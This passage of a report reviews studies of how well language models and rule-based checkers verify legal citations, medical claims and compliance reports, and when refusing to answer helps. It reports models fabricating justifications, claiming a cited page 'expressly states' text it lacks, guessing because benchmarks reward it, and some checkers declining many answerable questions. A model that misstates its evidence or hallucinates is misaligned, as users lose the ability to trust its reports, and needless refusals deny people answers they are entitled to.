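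On average, the seven models marked 15.4% of not-found claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of contradicted claims. A model can find a contradiction by comparing the claim with one sentence, but it has to check the whole opinion to establish that something is missing. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for much of the difference, and without it the averages are about 9.9% and 4.3%.

Gemini 3 Flash did almost equally well on both, so the difficulty is not a fixed limit of language models. But the same model also extracted the real examples from the briefs and apparently wrote the test claims, which may have made them easier for it to classify.

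Uncited precedents were the hardest alteration to detect, with an average accuracy of 72%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored only 24%. A language model may be the wrong tool for this check, since an ordinary text search of the opinion for the precedent's name should catch most of these claims. A search would be less useful for rulings attributed to the wrong judges, where accuracy averaged 86%. A dissent has no binding force, so presenting it as the court's ruling can make a rejected argument look like law.

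Demir and Canbaz also examined 27 claims that at least six models had mislabelled. The models often relied on prior knowledge of the law instead of the opinion, as in the section 600 example. All seven models were wrong on only eight claims, and the researchers suggest combining several models to reduce errors. A simple majority vote may not help, however, because at least four of the seven models were wrong on 158 claims (4.7%), while Gemini 3 Flash alone was wrong on about 3%.

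### When one page must support the claim

Lawyers usually cite a particular page, and checking that page is much harder than checking whether a case is relevant. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model configurations on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. He replaced some of the cited cases with unrelated ones, and in other citations he changed only the page number. Each model received the passage and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page. It then had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

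Verma also tried stricter instructions, telling the model to look on the page for any quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it discusses the same topic. The table gives results for court opinions.

| Model | Unrelated case caught | Wrong page caught | Correct citations flagged | Wrong page caught, strict instructions | Correct citations flagged, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
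| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

Almost every model recognised an unrelated case. When Verma substituted another case cited nearby in the same document, which would usually concern a similar subject, detection fell to between 74% and 93%. When Verma changed only the page, no model caught more than 61% of the errors.

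One passage quoted *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* for the rule that courts must analyse statements in context. Verma changed the page reference from 364, where the quotation appears, to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation relied on a sentence that does not appear on page 371. About two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed came with a similar explanation, that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not. A lawyer who reads the explanation without opening the page would be more confident in a wrong citation than before the check.

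When GPT-5 missed a wrong page in a passage with an exact quotation, the quotation was absent from that page 92% of the time. Searching the page for the quotation's exact words would have caught these errors, provided the search ignored differences in punctuation and line breaks.

Verma concludes that the strict instructions made models more suspicious of every citation without making them better at telling good ones from bad. This is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from flagging 11.9% of the correct citations in court opinions to flagging 36.4%. It is less true of Claude Opus 4.6. On briefs, the strict instructions raised the share of wrong pages Claude caught from 54.0% to 77.3%, while its false alarms rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%.

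All the models did better on briefs than on court opinions, perhaps because briefs make narrower statements. The best detection rate without strict instructions was 82.7%. False alarms would still take up a lawyer's time. In a brief with 50 correct citations, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would flag about seven and Claude Opus 4.6 about three.

The true detection rates may be somewhat higher than these figures. Three legal analysts reviewed 23 citations from each collection and agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. Some of the altered page numbers may therefore lead to pages that do support the claim.

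### Medical claims and their sources

The largest medical check uses SourceCheckup, a program that Wu and colleagues built to test whether the websites cited in an answer support it. It downloads each cited page, and a language model compares every statement in the answer with every source. The 2025 version covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, the rate mentioned in the opening section.

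To test GPT-4 as the judge, the 2024 version had three doctors label 284 pairs from GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's verdicts matched the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, which was higher than the average agreement between two doctors. The comparison favours the software, because a majority verdict removes some of the individual doctors' mistakes and so is easier to match than one doctor's verdict.

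SourceCheckup accepts a statement if any one of the answer's sources supports it, so the judge's chance of wrongly approving a statement also grows with the number of sources. If the judge wrongly approved 5% of unsupported statement-source pairs, and these errors were independent, an unsupported statement in an answer with five sources would have a 23% chance of passing (1 − 0.95^5). This effect would make the measured share of unsupported statements lower than the true share.

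A correct conclusion can also lack support. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (2026), Liang, Sheffield and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine asked GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 to assess 97 clinical trials for risk of bias, which means judging whether flaws in a trial, such as missing results for some patients, could have distorted its outcome. For each of a model's answers, a keyword search retrieved five passages from the trial report. GPT-5 then labelled the answer supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope, and had to quote the text it based the label on.

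Expert reviewers had already assessed the same trials. When the researchers reduced each judgement to two categories, the models agreed with the experts on 78% to 98% of answers, depending on the type of bias. The study's abstract gives a range of 90% to 98%, which leaves out two of the five types. GPT-5's overall conclusions matched the experts' every time, but the retrieved passages supported only about 63% of those conclusions. Across the three models, the passages supported 60% to 65% of all answers.

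The models may have invented fewer than a third of their answers. Support rose on every topic as the researchers increased the number of passages from one to three and then to five, the most they tried, so some of the "unsupported" answers probably had evidence elsewhere in the report. Other answers may have depended on what a report left out, such as how patients were assigned to treatments, in which case there would be no passage to quote.

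GPT-3.5 labelled far more answers "out of scope" than GPT-5 did when both judged the same material, so the reported rates depend on the judge as well as on the answers and the search.

Software can label every source correctly and still give a wrong impression of the evidence as a whole. Several papers may report on the same clinical trial, and together they are weaker evidence than the same number of papers on separate trials. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. GPT-5.5 first read the main report of the STRIVE trial. It was then asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial, and it correctly chose a report on the ARISE trial in all ten attempts. But when it assessed the evidence in a separate conversation, it counted a later analysis of STRIVE as independent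 confirmation in all five attempts.

GPT-5.5 made the same mistake on two other medical claims. In two further cases, it made the mistake in four of five attempts, but never when the researchers told it to group papers by trial. Five medical claims are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the instruction is easy to add.

### Repairing an answer

A checker that finds an unsupported claim can delete it, warn the reader or try to correct it. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026), Vladika, Domres and colleagues tested a correction loop on questions about cancer treatment and neurology. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 carried out each step:

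1. It wrote an answer from seven passages of medical guidelines.
2. It split the answer into facts, typically seven.
3. For each fact, software retrieved seven new passages, and GPT-4o labelled the fact true or false.
4. It rewrote each false fact and returned to step 3, up to three times.
5. It rewrote the full answer to include the corrected facts.

The new search in step 3 gave better recall and precision than reusing the passages from step 1. The checker also treated the user's question as a source. Otherwise it would have rejected correct details about the patient, such as age, because no guideline contains them.

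Medical experts reviewed the results on four sets of questions. The researchers used the validation set, which covered prostate cancer, to choose their instructions. The test set added breast cancer. The tumour board questions came from real cases at a hospital meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment, and the neurology questions came from an earlier study.

| | Validation | Test | Tumour board | Neurology |
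|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Facts | 428 | 404 | 519 | 474 |
| False facts caught (recall) | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Warnings that were right (precision) | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Hallucinations caught | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

Recall was much lower on the three sets that the researchers had not used for tuning. Adding four worked examples to the instructions had raised recall on the validation set from 44% to 78%, but also increased false alarms. Much of that gain apparently did not carry over to new questions. GPT-4o also checked its own writing, so it may have repeated some of its original mistakes.

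The abstract reports "an 80% hallucination detection rate", which is not in the table above. It comes from a separate experiment in which MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, replaced GPT-4o on the validation set. The abstract places this figure next to "up to a 50% overall answer improvement", but that improvement came from GPT-4o on the tumour board questions. There, GPT-4o caught only 25% of hallucinations, which the study defines as incorrect statements that contradict established knowledge.

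The rates for hallucinations are also very uncertain. Experts classified about 2% of the 404 facts in the test set as hallucinations, or around eight, so 38% probably means the checker caught three. The other sets had even fewer hallucinations. Overall recall is a better measure because it also includes inaccurate statements and facts that lacked necessary information or context.

On the tumour board questions, the loop improved 20 of 40 answers and made three worse. There was more to correct because these answers contained 13 facts on average, about twice as many as those in the test set, and no guideline passage could answer the questions directly. But only one medically trained scientist, working under supervision, judged these answers. On the test set, where the loop improved 10% of answers, four physicians judged the answers independently and without knowing which had been corrected.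 The larger improvement was therefore evaluated less rigorously. Improved answers could also still contain errors, since the checker missed more than half of the false facts.

Rewriting an answer can introduce new errors. On the tumour board questions, when the checker wrongly rejected a true fact, the correction made it false in 17% of cases. In the experiment with other models on the validation set, this happened in 44% of cases for MedGemma 27B and 50% for Llama 3 70B. MedGemma still improved 30% of answers and worsened 6%. OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical version of Llama, improved only 4% and worsened 10%, even though 88% of its warnings were right. An organisation therefore needs to test the corrections as well as the warnings. If the corrections are poor, it would be safer to show a reviewer the rejected claim and the relevant passage.

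Whether the fact-checking loop beat a simpler method called self-refine depended on the model. In self-refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without checking each fact against documents. The researchers compared the two on AMEGA, a benchmark that scores answers about 20 patient cases against medical guidelines. GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 26.5 with fact-checking and to 28.3 with self-refine. For Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, fact-checking raised the score from 20.2 to 24.6 and self-refine only to 21.0. Three recent Gemini models gained about equally from both.

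Fact-checking can also show which guideline passage supports each fact. In one test, GPT-4o ranked the correct passage first in 75% of cases and in its top three in 92%. The full process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the original answer.

### Why high test scores do not carry over

Demir and Canbaz measured accuracy of up to 97%, while the correction loop missed about half of the false facts in new questions. The tests differed in subjects, models and conditions.

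PARCEL supplies the full decision, so the checker cannot fail by retrieving the wrong passage. The correction loop had to find its evidence in a collection of guidelines, and experiments by Liang and colleagues show how much the number of passages alone can change a checker's verdict. Outside PARCEL, legal checkers also face the problem of finding the right evidence. In the previous section's test with planted errors, GPT-5 had to find the opinions itself and caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings.

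The errors in PARCEL are also artificial. A language model made them using seven fixed methods, and most change one identifiable thing, such as a name or an outcome. Real errors can be less distinct. A draft may stretch a rule slightly beyond the facts of the case, or combine two correct statements into a misleading one. Verma first asked a language model to create subtle errors for his test, but gave this up because the model often changed text unrelated to the citation.

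A checker's warnings look more reliable when errors are common, and three-quarters of PARCEL's claims are unsupported. If any label other than "supported" counts as a warning, the seven models caught an average of 84.6% of not-found claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of supported ones. In PARCEL as a whole, about 99% of their warnings were justified. With the same detection and false alarm rates, only two-thirds of warnings would be justified in a draft where 5% of claims lack support.

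When errors are rare, a program can also have high accuracy while missing most of them. About 8% of the facts in GPT-4o's validation answers were false, so a program that labelled every fact true would have been 92% accurate without catching a single false one. GPT-4o's accuracy was 95%, only three points higher, although it caught 78% of the false facts.

Ryan and colleagues found a similar contrast in one study. They gave GPT-4o 20 short statements about medicines, half of them false, and its verdicts matched those of three pharmacists every time. They also had it check a full answer that GPT-4o wrote in September 2024 to a woman who takes the acne drug isotretinoin and thinks she may be pregnant. Isotretinoin can seriously harm a fetus, so the pharmacists wanted her to stop taking it at once.

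The answer first advised her to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test, then, in its conclusion, to stop immediately. It also understated the importance of folic acid. GPT-4o labelled all 13 claims it found as true, while the pharmacists rated three of their 16 claims as only mostly true. GPT-4o also missed the conflicting advice about when to stop when given a second prompt specifically to look for contradictions.

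## Can fixed rules and logic checks catch errors in compliance work?

Fixed rules can catch errors that someone has described exactly in advance, such as a missing field, an unknown drug name or a total that does not add up. They miss errors that satisfy the rules, such as a plausible but wrong date. Software that translates a policy into formal logic can test more complicated requirements, but only if the translation is accurate. In a test by its developers, Amazon's commercial version of this software also blocked 85% of correct statements.

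The evidence from compliance work is thinner than that from law and medicine. The most detailed study of drug safety reports tested its main rule on 20 cases. The tests of strict formats used maths problems and word puzzles, and the main figures for logic checks come from the company that sells them. None of these tests covered tax calculations, financial filings or money-laundering alerts. Das and colleagues measured errors in answers about the GDPR, but not how many of those errors a validator would catch.

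### Four checks on one report

Suppose a bank in a fictional country uses a language model to draft reports on large transfers. The bank's policy reads: "A customer is high risk if the customer or a close relative holds public office. All other customers are low risk." A minister's brother sends two transfers abroad, and the model drafts this report:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Customer number | 20417 |
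| Customer holds public office | No |
| Close relative holds public office | Yes |
| Transfers | 6,000 and 9,000 |
| Total | 15,000 |
| Risk level | Low |

The risk level should be "high". The report passes a format check because every field is present and has the right type of value. It also passes a check against lists of permitted values, because 20417 is a real customer number and "low" is one of the bank's two risk levels. An arithmetic rule confirms the total. Only a cross-field rule catches the error, by comparing the risk level with the two answers about public office. If either answer is "yes", the level must be "high", so the rule rejects the report.

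The bank then has a language model translate the whole policy into logic, so that staff no longer need to write each rule by hand. Let C mean that the customer holds public office, R that a close relative does, and H that the customer is high risk. The correct translation is:

H ⇔ (C ∨ R)

The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∨ means "or". Suppose the model writes H ⇔ (C ∧ R) instead, where ∧ means "and". C is false for the minister's brother and R is true, so the wrong formula classifies him as low risk. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical rules, will then produce a valid proof that the report is right, but the proof applies to a different policy.

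An accurate translation would not help if the facts were wrong. If the draft had wrongly said that no relative held public office, it would have passed every check.

| Check | What a pass guarantees | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Every field is present and has the right form | Any of the values |
| Permitted values and identifiers | Every value is on the list | The value may belong to another customer or drug |
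| Arithmetic and cross-field rules | The fields agree in the ways the rules require | The fields may agree and all be false, or a rule may be missing |
| Logic | The statement follows from the translated policy and the stated facts | The translation or the facts |

### Do strict formats lower the quality of answers?

Software can check the format after the model has finished, or enforce it while the model writes. The second method, constrained decoding, works one token at a time. The software sets the probability of any token that can't lead to a permitted output to zero, then scales up the others so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model filling in a risk level gives "low" a probability of 50%, "high" 30% and "moderate" 20%. If the form does not permit "moderate", the probabilities rise to 62.5% for "low" and 37.5% for "high", so the wrong answer becomes more likely along with the right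 one.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general formula for the probability of the correct answer Y* under a constraint:

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

P(Y*) is the probability of the correct answer without the constraint. Each Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step in generating the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the constraint cannot make the correct answer less likely. This holds only if the model's prompt and earlier reasoning stay the same and the form permits the correct answer. For example, if a form offers only "low" and "high" but the correct answer is "unknown", the model has to enter something false.

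Several earlier studies found that strict formats make models less accurate. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) attributes this to constraints distorting a model's probabilities. They tested this on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using maths problems and a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several names.

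On the puzzle, four of six Qwen models scored 13 to 21 points lower when they had to reason inside a form written in JSON, a common format for labelled data, than when they reasoned freely and a second step extracted the answer. When the reasoning stayed the same, enforcing the form of the final answer raised accuracy for all six models, by 2.8 to 5.8 points, so the constraint itself did not cause the loss. Rules that excluded impossible answers, such as a three-letter answer for four names, helped more consistently than rules about format alone.

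These results suggest that a compliance system should let the model reason in ordinary text before it fills in the form. But the test forms had only one or two fields, and a long regulatory form may cause other problems.

Even simple forms may be difficult for very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a format can take up much of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The main danger is a wrong answer in a valid format, because the next program will accept it.

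The choice of software also affects accuracy. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) notes that programs can interpret the same format differently, for example in where they allow spaces. With the same Gemma model, accuracy ranged from 73% to 80% depending on the program. An organisation that changes this software should therefore test its system again.

### Checking drug names in safety reports

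Drug companies collect reports of suspected side effects and pass them to regulators. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), Hakim, Painter and colleagues tested checks on such reports at the drug company GSK, which paid for the study. A journal version, *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*, followed in 2025. The researchers trained mt5-xl, an older multilingual model, to turn Japanese reports into English narratives. Drug safety experts reviewed 210 of these and judged 35% clinically accurate. About 60% contained wrong information about a drug, such as its name, and 64% had a wrong date or time.

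The researchers treated an invented drug name as a "never event", an error that the system must always prevent. Their software searches the Japanese and English texts for every name in GSK's drug dictionary, matches each drug's brand and generic names, and compares the drugs named in each text. If a drug appears in only one text, the report leaves the normal process for correction. In a random sample of 20 cases, the software caught every invented drug name that the experts had found.

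A perfect result on 20 cases is weak evidence that the check never fails. Even if all 20 had contained an invented name, a check that misses 14% of invented names would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20).

The check also ignores misspelled names, because they are not in the dictionary. If the translation spells a drug correctly in one place and wrongly in another, the two lists match and the misspelling passes. The check would also miss the error if a patient took two drugs and the translation attributed the reaction to the wrong one, since both names would still appear in both texts.

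Comparing side effects was harder than comparing drug names. The software used MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary with about 28,000 preferred terms, but people often describe reactions in everyday words. Many of the human translations also contained side effects that the software could not match, so blocking reports that failed this check would cause many false alarms.

Hakim and colleagues also tested whether the model's uncertainty about each word could direct reviewers to errors. Accurate translations had higher average uncertainty than inaccurate ones. If GSK had sent reviewers only the most uncertain translations, it would have tended to pick the more accurate ones.

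Another check measured how closely an incoming document resembled earlier safety reports, to keep out irrelevant material. Given one genuine report and one irrelevant document, it would rate the irrelevant one as more unusual about 80% of the time.

Current models are much stronger than mt5-xl, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs, but the weaknesses of the name check do not depend on the model. There is also little other research to compare it with. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review from August 2026, placed only six studies in its category for guardrails, documentation and similar support.

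A list of names cannot show whether the evidence justifies a conclusion. *Confident but unsupported*, a paper on assessments of drug-induced liver injury, warns that a model with no records may treat the lack of evidence as a sign that a drug is safe.

### Answers that pass every rule

A larger test of fixed rules comes from medicine. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) applied five checks to clinical advice from five language models. The checks covered the answer's format and completeness, the limits of the model's authority, its use of software tools, and its consistency across altered versions of a case. If an answer failed, the software prompted the model to repair it. If the repair also failed, the software withheld the answer and referred the case to a clinician.

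With referral available, at most 6% of the outputs that reached users broke a rule. Without it, the share ranged from 0% to 50% depending on the model. Qwen 2.5 7B repaired fewer than 10% of its failures, largely because the repair step could not parse its badly formatted answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that repaired at least 75% of their failures.

The low rates with referral are partly a result of the design, because the software withheld answers that broke its rules before the researchers counted violations in the remaining outputs. On 1,000 cases from HealthBench Hard, a separate medical test, Llama 3.1 8B had no violations after these checks, but its answers scored only 0.02 to 0.07 out of 1 for quality.

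One emergency physician also reviewed 50 outputs from a system running the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Of the 30 answers that had passed every check, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The errors included a misread laboratory result and a missed neurological emergency. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few answers and only one reviewer (the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 34%). A compliance report could likewise follow all of a bank's rules but misjudge why a customer was moving money.

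### How a commercial logic check works

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a logic check for organisations that must follow written policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure. A paper mostly by AWS researchers gives more detail. Its first version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), appeared that November. In a fuller version, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe these steps:

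1. A language model translates the policy into logical rules, which experts can inspect and correct.
2. When a chatbot produces an answer, three language models separately translate it into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver tests whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver then tests the conclusion. It is valid if it follows from the policy and the premises, and invalid if it contradicts them. If neither is the case, the solver gives one example in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false.

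The method is useful when several rules interact. In one example, a park charges $50 for a ticket, with discounts for the low season and for older visitors, plus a processing fee and tax. Visitors can also buy credits at a discount, but using them limits the age discount. A chatbot tells an older visitor with $35.40 that they cannot afford a low-season ticket. The solver finds that buying $15 of credit for $9 brings the total cost to about $35.34, so the chatbot's answer is invalid. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted that answer.

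An and colleagues then tested the service on 1,689 statements from the ConditionalQA-logic set, of which 1,131 were valid. They compared the service with language models that judged the statements directly. The table shows their results recalculated as recall, false alarms and precision, with every stopped statement counted as a warning.

| Checker | Invalid statements stopped | Valid statements stopped | Warnings that were right |
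|---|---|---|---|
| AWS check, three translations agree | 98% | 85% | 36% |
| AWS check, one translation | 95% | 72% | 39% |
| Three model judges, all agree | 95% | 68% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 91% | 45% | 50% |
| Model judge that assesses an answer span by span | 85% | 29% | 59% |

The paper's main result is a "soundness" above 99%. This is the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals:

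soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A checker that rejected everything would score 100% on soundness. The AWS check approved only 179 statements, 10 of them (5.6%) wrongly. Overall, 42.4% of its decisions were right. The advertised 99% is close to its soundness score, although it may come from a different test. A buyer should ask what share of correct answers the check will approve.

A warning from this check means very little, because 36% of the statements it stopped were not valid, compared with about 33% of all the statements. A pass is more informative, since 94% of the approved statements were valid. The check could therefore suit an organisation that wants to release a few answers automatically and has staff to review the rest, which in this test would have been 89% of the statements.

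Researchers outside AWS have tried similar methods. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) used a solver to test whether the diagnoses in model-written radiology reports followed from the findings in the same report. Removing unsupported diagnoses improved precision but modestly reduced recall. However, if the model misreads a scan, a wrong diagnosis may still pass the check because it follows from the false findings.

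*VERAFI* (2025) translates financial rules into logic and puts them in the model's prompt, along with plain-language versions. The rules may guide the model, but this step does not test whether the answer follows them.

### When the policy translation is wrong

The three translations in the AWS service help prevent misreadings of an answer, but they do not protect against a mistake in the translation of the policy itself, which all later checks rely on. In the bank example, the wrong "and" would affect every customer who does not hold office but has a relative who does. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the general point that no later check can recover a condition the formal policy leaves out.

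Mistakes in translating policies into logic may be common. In *Inverting the Shield* (2026), language models translated policies from 16 sources into logic, and another model judged 92% of the translations correct. If each rule in a 20-rule policy had a 92% chance of being translated correctly, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 were correct would be 19% (0.92^20).

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* recommends checking a translation by confirming that every written requirement has at least one formal rule and by searching the rules for contradictions. The bank's wrong formula would pass both checks, because it covers the requirement and contradicts no other rule.

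Concrete cases are more likely to expose the error. The AWS service can use a solver to generate examples of what the translated policy implies. One might be a customer rated low-risk even though their brother is a minister, which a compliance officer should recognise as wrong.

Another option is to write two formal versions of the same rules and compare them. *MANTRA* (2026) does this for the rules that AI agents must follow, using a solver to search for a sequence of actions that one version allows and the other forbids. The search cannot find a mistake that both versions share.

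Experts also need a readable account of what the formal rules do. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to policies that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest task, reviewers were right 39% of the time without help and 93% with a tool that summarised which requests a policy allowed.

### Valid citations with weak support

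Fixed rules can also test whether an answer matches its sources. *CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each sentence before the user sees the answer. The sentence must cite one of the retrieved passages and either share at least 10% of its words with that passage or have an embedding similarity to it of at least 0.40. If an answer fails, the model gets one more attempt, and after a second failure the system declines to answer.

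These thresholds are low. Suppose a passage requires a landlord to return a deposit within 30 days, and the model writes, "The landlord must return the deposit within 60 days." Seven of the sentence's eight different words could match the passage, so the false deadline would pass easily.

On 150 questions about housing law, the system reached 98.3% accuracy and produced no hallucinations by its own criteria. Barua and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 8.7% when they switched validation off, although the search still found the right passages. With validation on, the system rewrote only 0.9% of its answers and wrongly declined 1.8% of the questions it could have answered. Removing a check that affected so few answers should not change nine answers in ten, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

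The system did worse on other documents:

| | Privacy policies (200 questions) | Contracts (50 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid citations | 100% | 100% |
| Evidence support | 81.3% | 36.0% |
| Accurate answers | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| Answerable questions declined | 18.7% | 56.0% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 23.5% | 8.0% |

For privacy policies, the evidence support rate and the rate of wrongly declined questions add up to exactly 100%. The support rate therefore seems to count every answer the system gave to an answerable question as supported, which makes it a poor measure of whether those answers were right. Strict scoring may explain part of the low accuracy, because the reference answers were long extracts and the system often gave short ones. But the validator also let through answers to almost a quarter of the questions that the policies could not answer.

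### Combining fixed checks with a model's review

*An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* (Sokolova, Kosenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes Alvessa, a system that answers questions about genes and possible drug targets. Alvessa combines fixed checks, which can compare identifiers exactly, with a language model, which can judge what a sentence means.

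The fixed half confirms that each citation points to a retrieved record. It also searches each statement for identifiers, such as the codes for genes and genetic variants, and flags any that do not appear in the cited evidence. The other half is a language model that reads each statement with its evidence and labels it supported, partly supported or unsupported. It can catch an exaggeration that contains only genuine identifiers. A statement fails if either half rejects it, and the system sends failed answers back for revision.

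To test the combination, the researchers had another language model insert errors into Alvessa's answers. With access to the evidence, the checks caught all the contradictions and wrong identifiers, 92.3% of the overstatements and 92.1% of the wrong numbers. Without the evidence, they caught 61.3% of the wrong identifiers and only 13.2% of the wrong numbers. Both halves were tested together, so the rates do not show how much each contributed.

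The same design could suit compliance reports, where customer numbers, drug codes and section numbers also have fixed forms. But either half can reject a statement, so the design produces false alarms from both. A citation checker has the same problem when it flags every paper missing from any one of several databases.

In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a system for exploring arguments in logical form, only fixed checks can block an answer. Software compares every citation with the document collection and every quotation with the exact passage, and the model gets one chance to correct a failed draft. When a user adds a rule in ordinary English, one model call translates it into logic and a second checks the translation against the request. The user sees any mismatches it finds but can still accept the rule.

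## Does making the system refuse when unsure reduce harm?

Making a system refuse when unsure reduces wrong answers if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Whether it also reduces harm depends on what happens to the people whose questions go unanswered. Leading models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. In tests from autumn 2026, among the factual questions each model did not answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% and Gemini 4 Argon to 4%.

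### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and a refusal is worth 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer is worth on average:

p − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero, and so better than refusing, only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good (c = 1), the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the harm is nine times the benefit (c = 9), the threshold is 90%. A lawyer collecting leads that will be checked later may be close to the first case, while a nurse asking for a maximum dose is closer to the second.

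In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model is 95% confident on 40, 80% on 20, 60% on 20 and 30% on 20, and its accuracy in each group equals its confidence.

| System answers if confidence exceeds | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 72 | 28 | 44 | −180 |
| 50% | 80 | 66 | 14 | 52 | −60 |
| 75% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 48 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 36 | 20 |

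The 50% threshold scores best when c = 1 and the 90% threshold when c = 9, as the formula predicts. Compared with answering everything, the 90% threshold removes 26 of the 28 errors but also withholds 34 of the 72 right answers.

### When confidence is a poor guide

Researchers call a model calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and likewise at other levels. Suppose the model in the example is overconfident, and only 80% of its 40 surest answers are right. With a 90% threshold, it gives 32 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If c = 9, it scores −40, which is worse than refusing every question.

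An organisation can correct this by testing the system on questions with known answers and raising the confidence threshold. But no threshold helps if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, because refusing then discards right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and 28% of the remaining answers are still wrong.

A rule such as "refuse below 90% confidence" does little unless a model is more accurate when it states higher confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems. The two rose together for GPT-5 and o4-mini, but for the other leading models in the test, accuracy hardly changed with stated confidence. Training a Qwen3 model with many different penalties for error produced a strong link between its confidence and accuracy. Maths problems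 have a single right answer, so the result may not carry over to legal or medical advice.

A system can therefore decline often without declining the questions it would answer wrongly. In Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools, Ask Practical Law AI left far more answers incomplete than Lexis+ AI did, but hallucinated just as often. Refusal thresholds also need testing on each kind of document, because Barua and colleagues' system wrongly declined contract questions about three times as often as privacy policy questions.

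Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" in a different sense in their proof that calibrated models must hallucinate. The term describes the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text after the first stage of training, before later training can teach it to decline to answer.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on tests that penalise a wrong answer no more than a refusal. These tests have c = 0 in the threshold rule, so the threshold is zero. The researchers prove that refusing is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its grading scale may rate a refusal below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores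 better than a refusal when the search finds nothing useful.

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose that tests of language models should also state the scoring in each question. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

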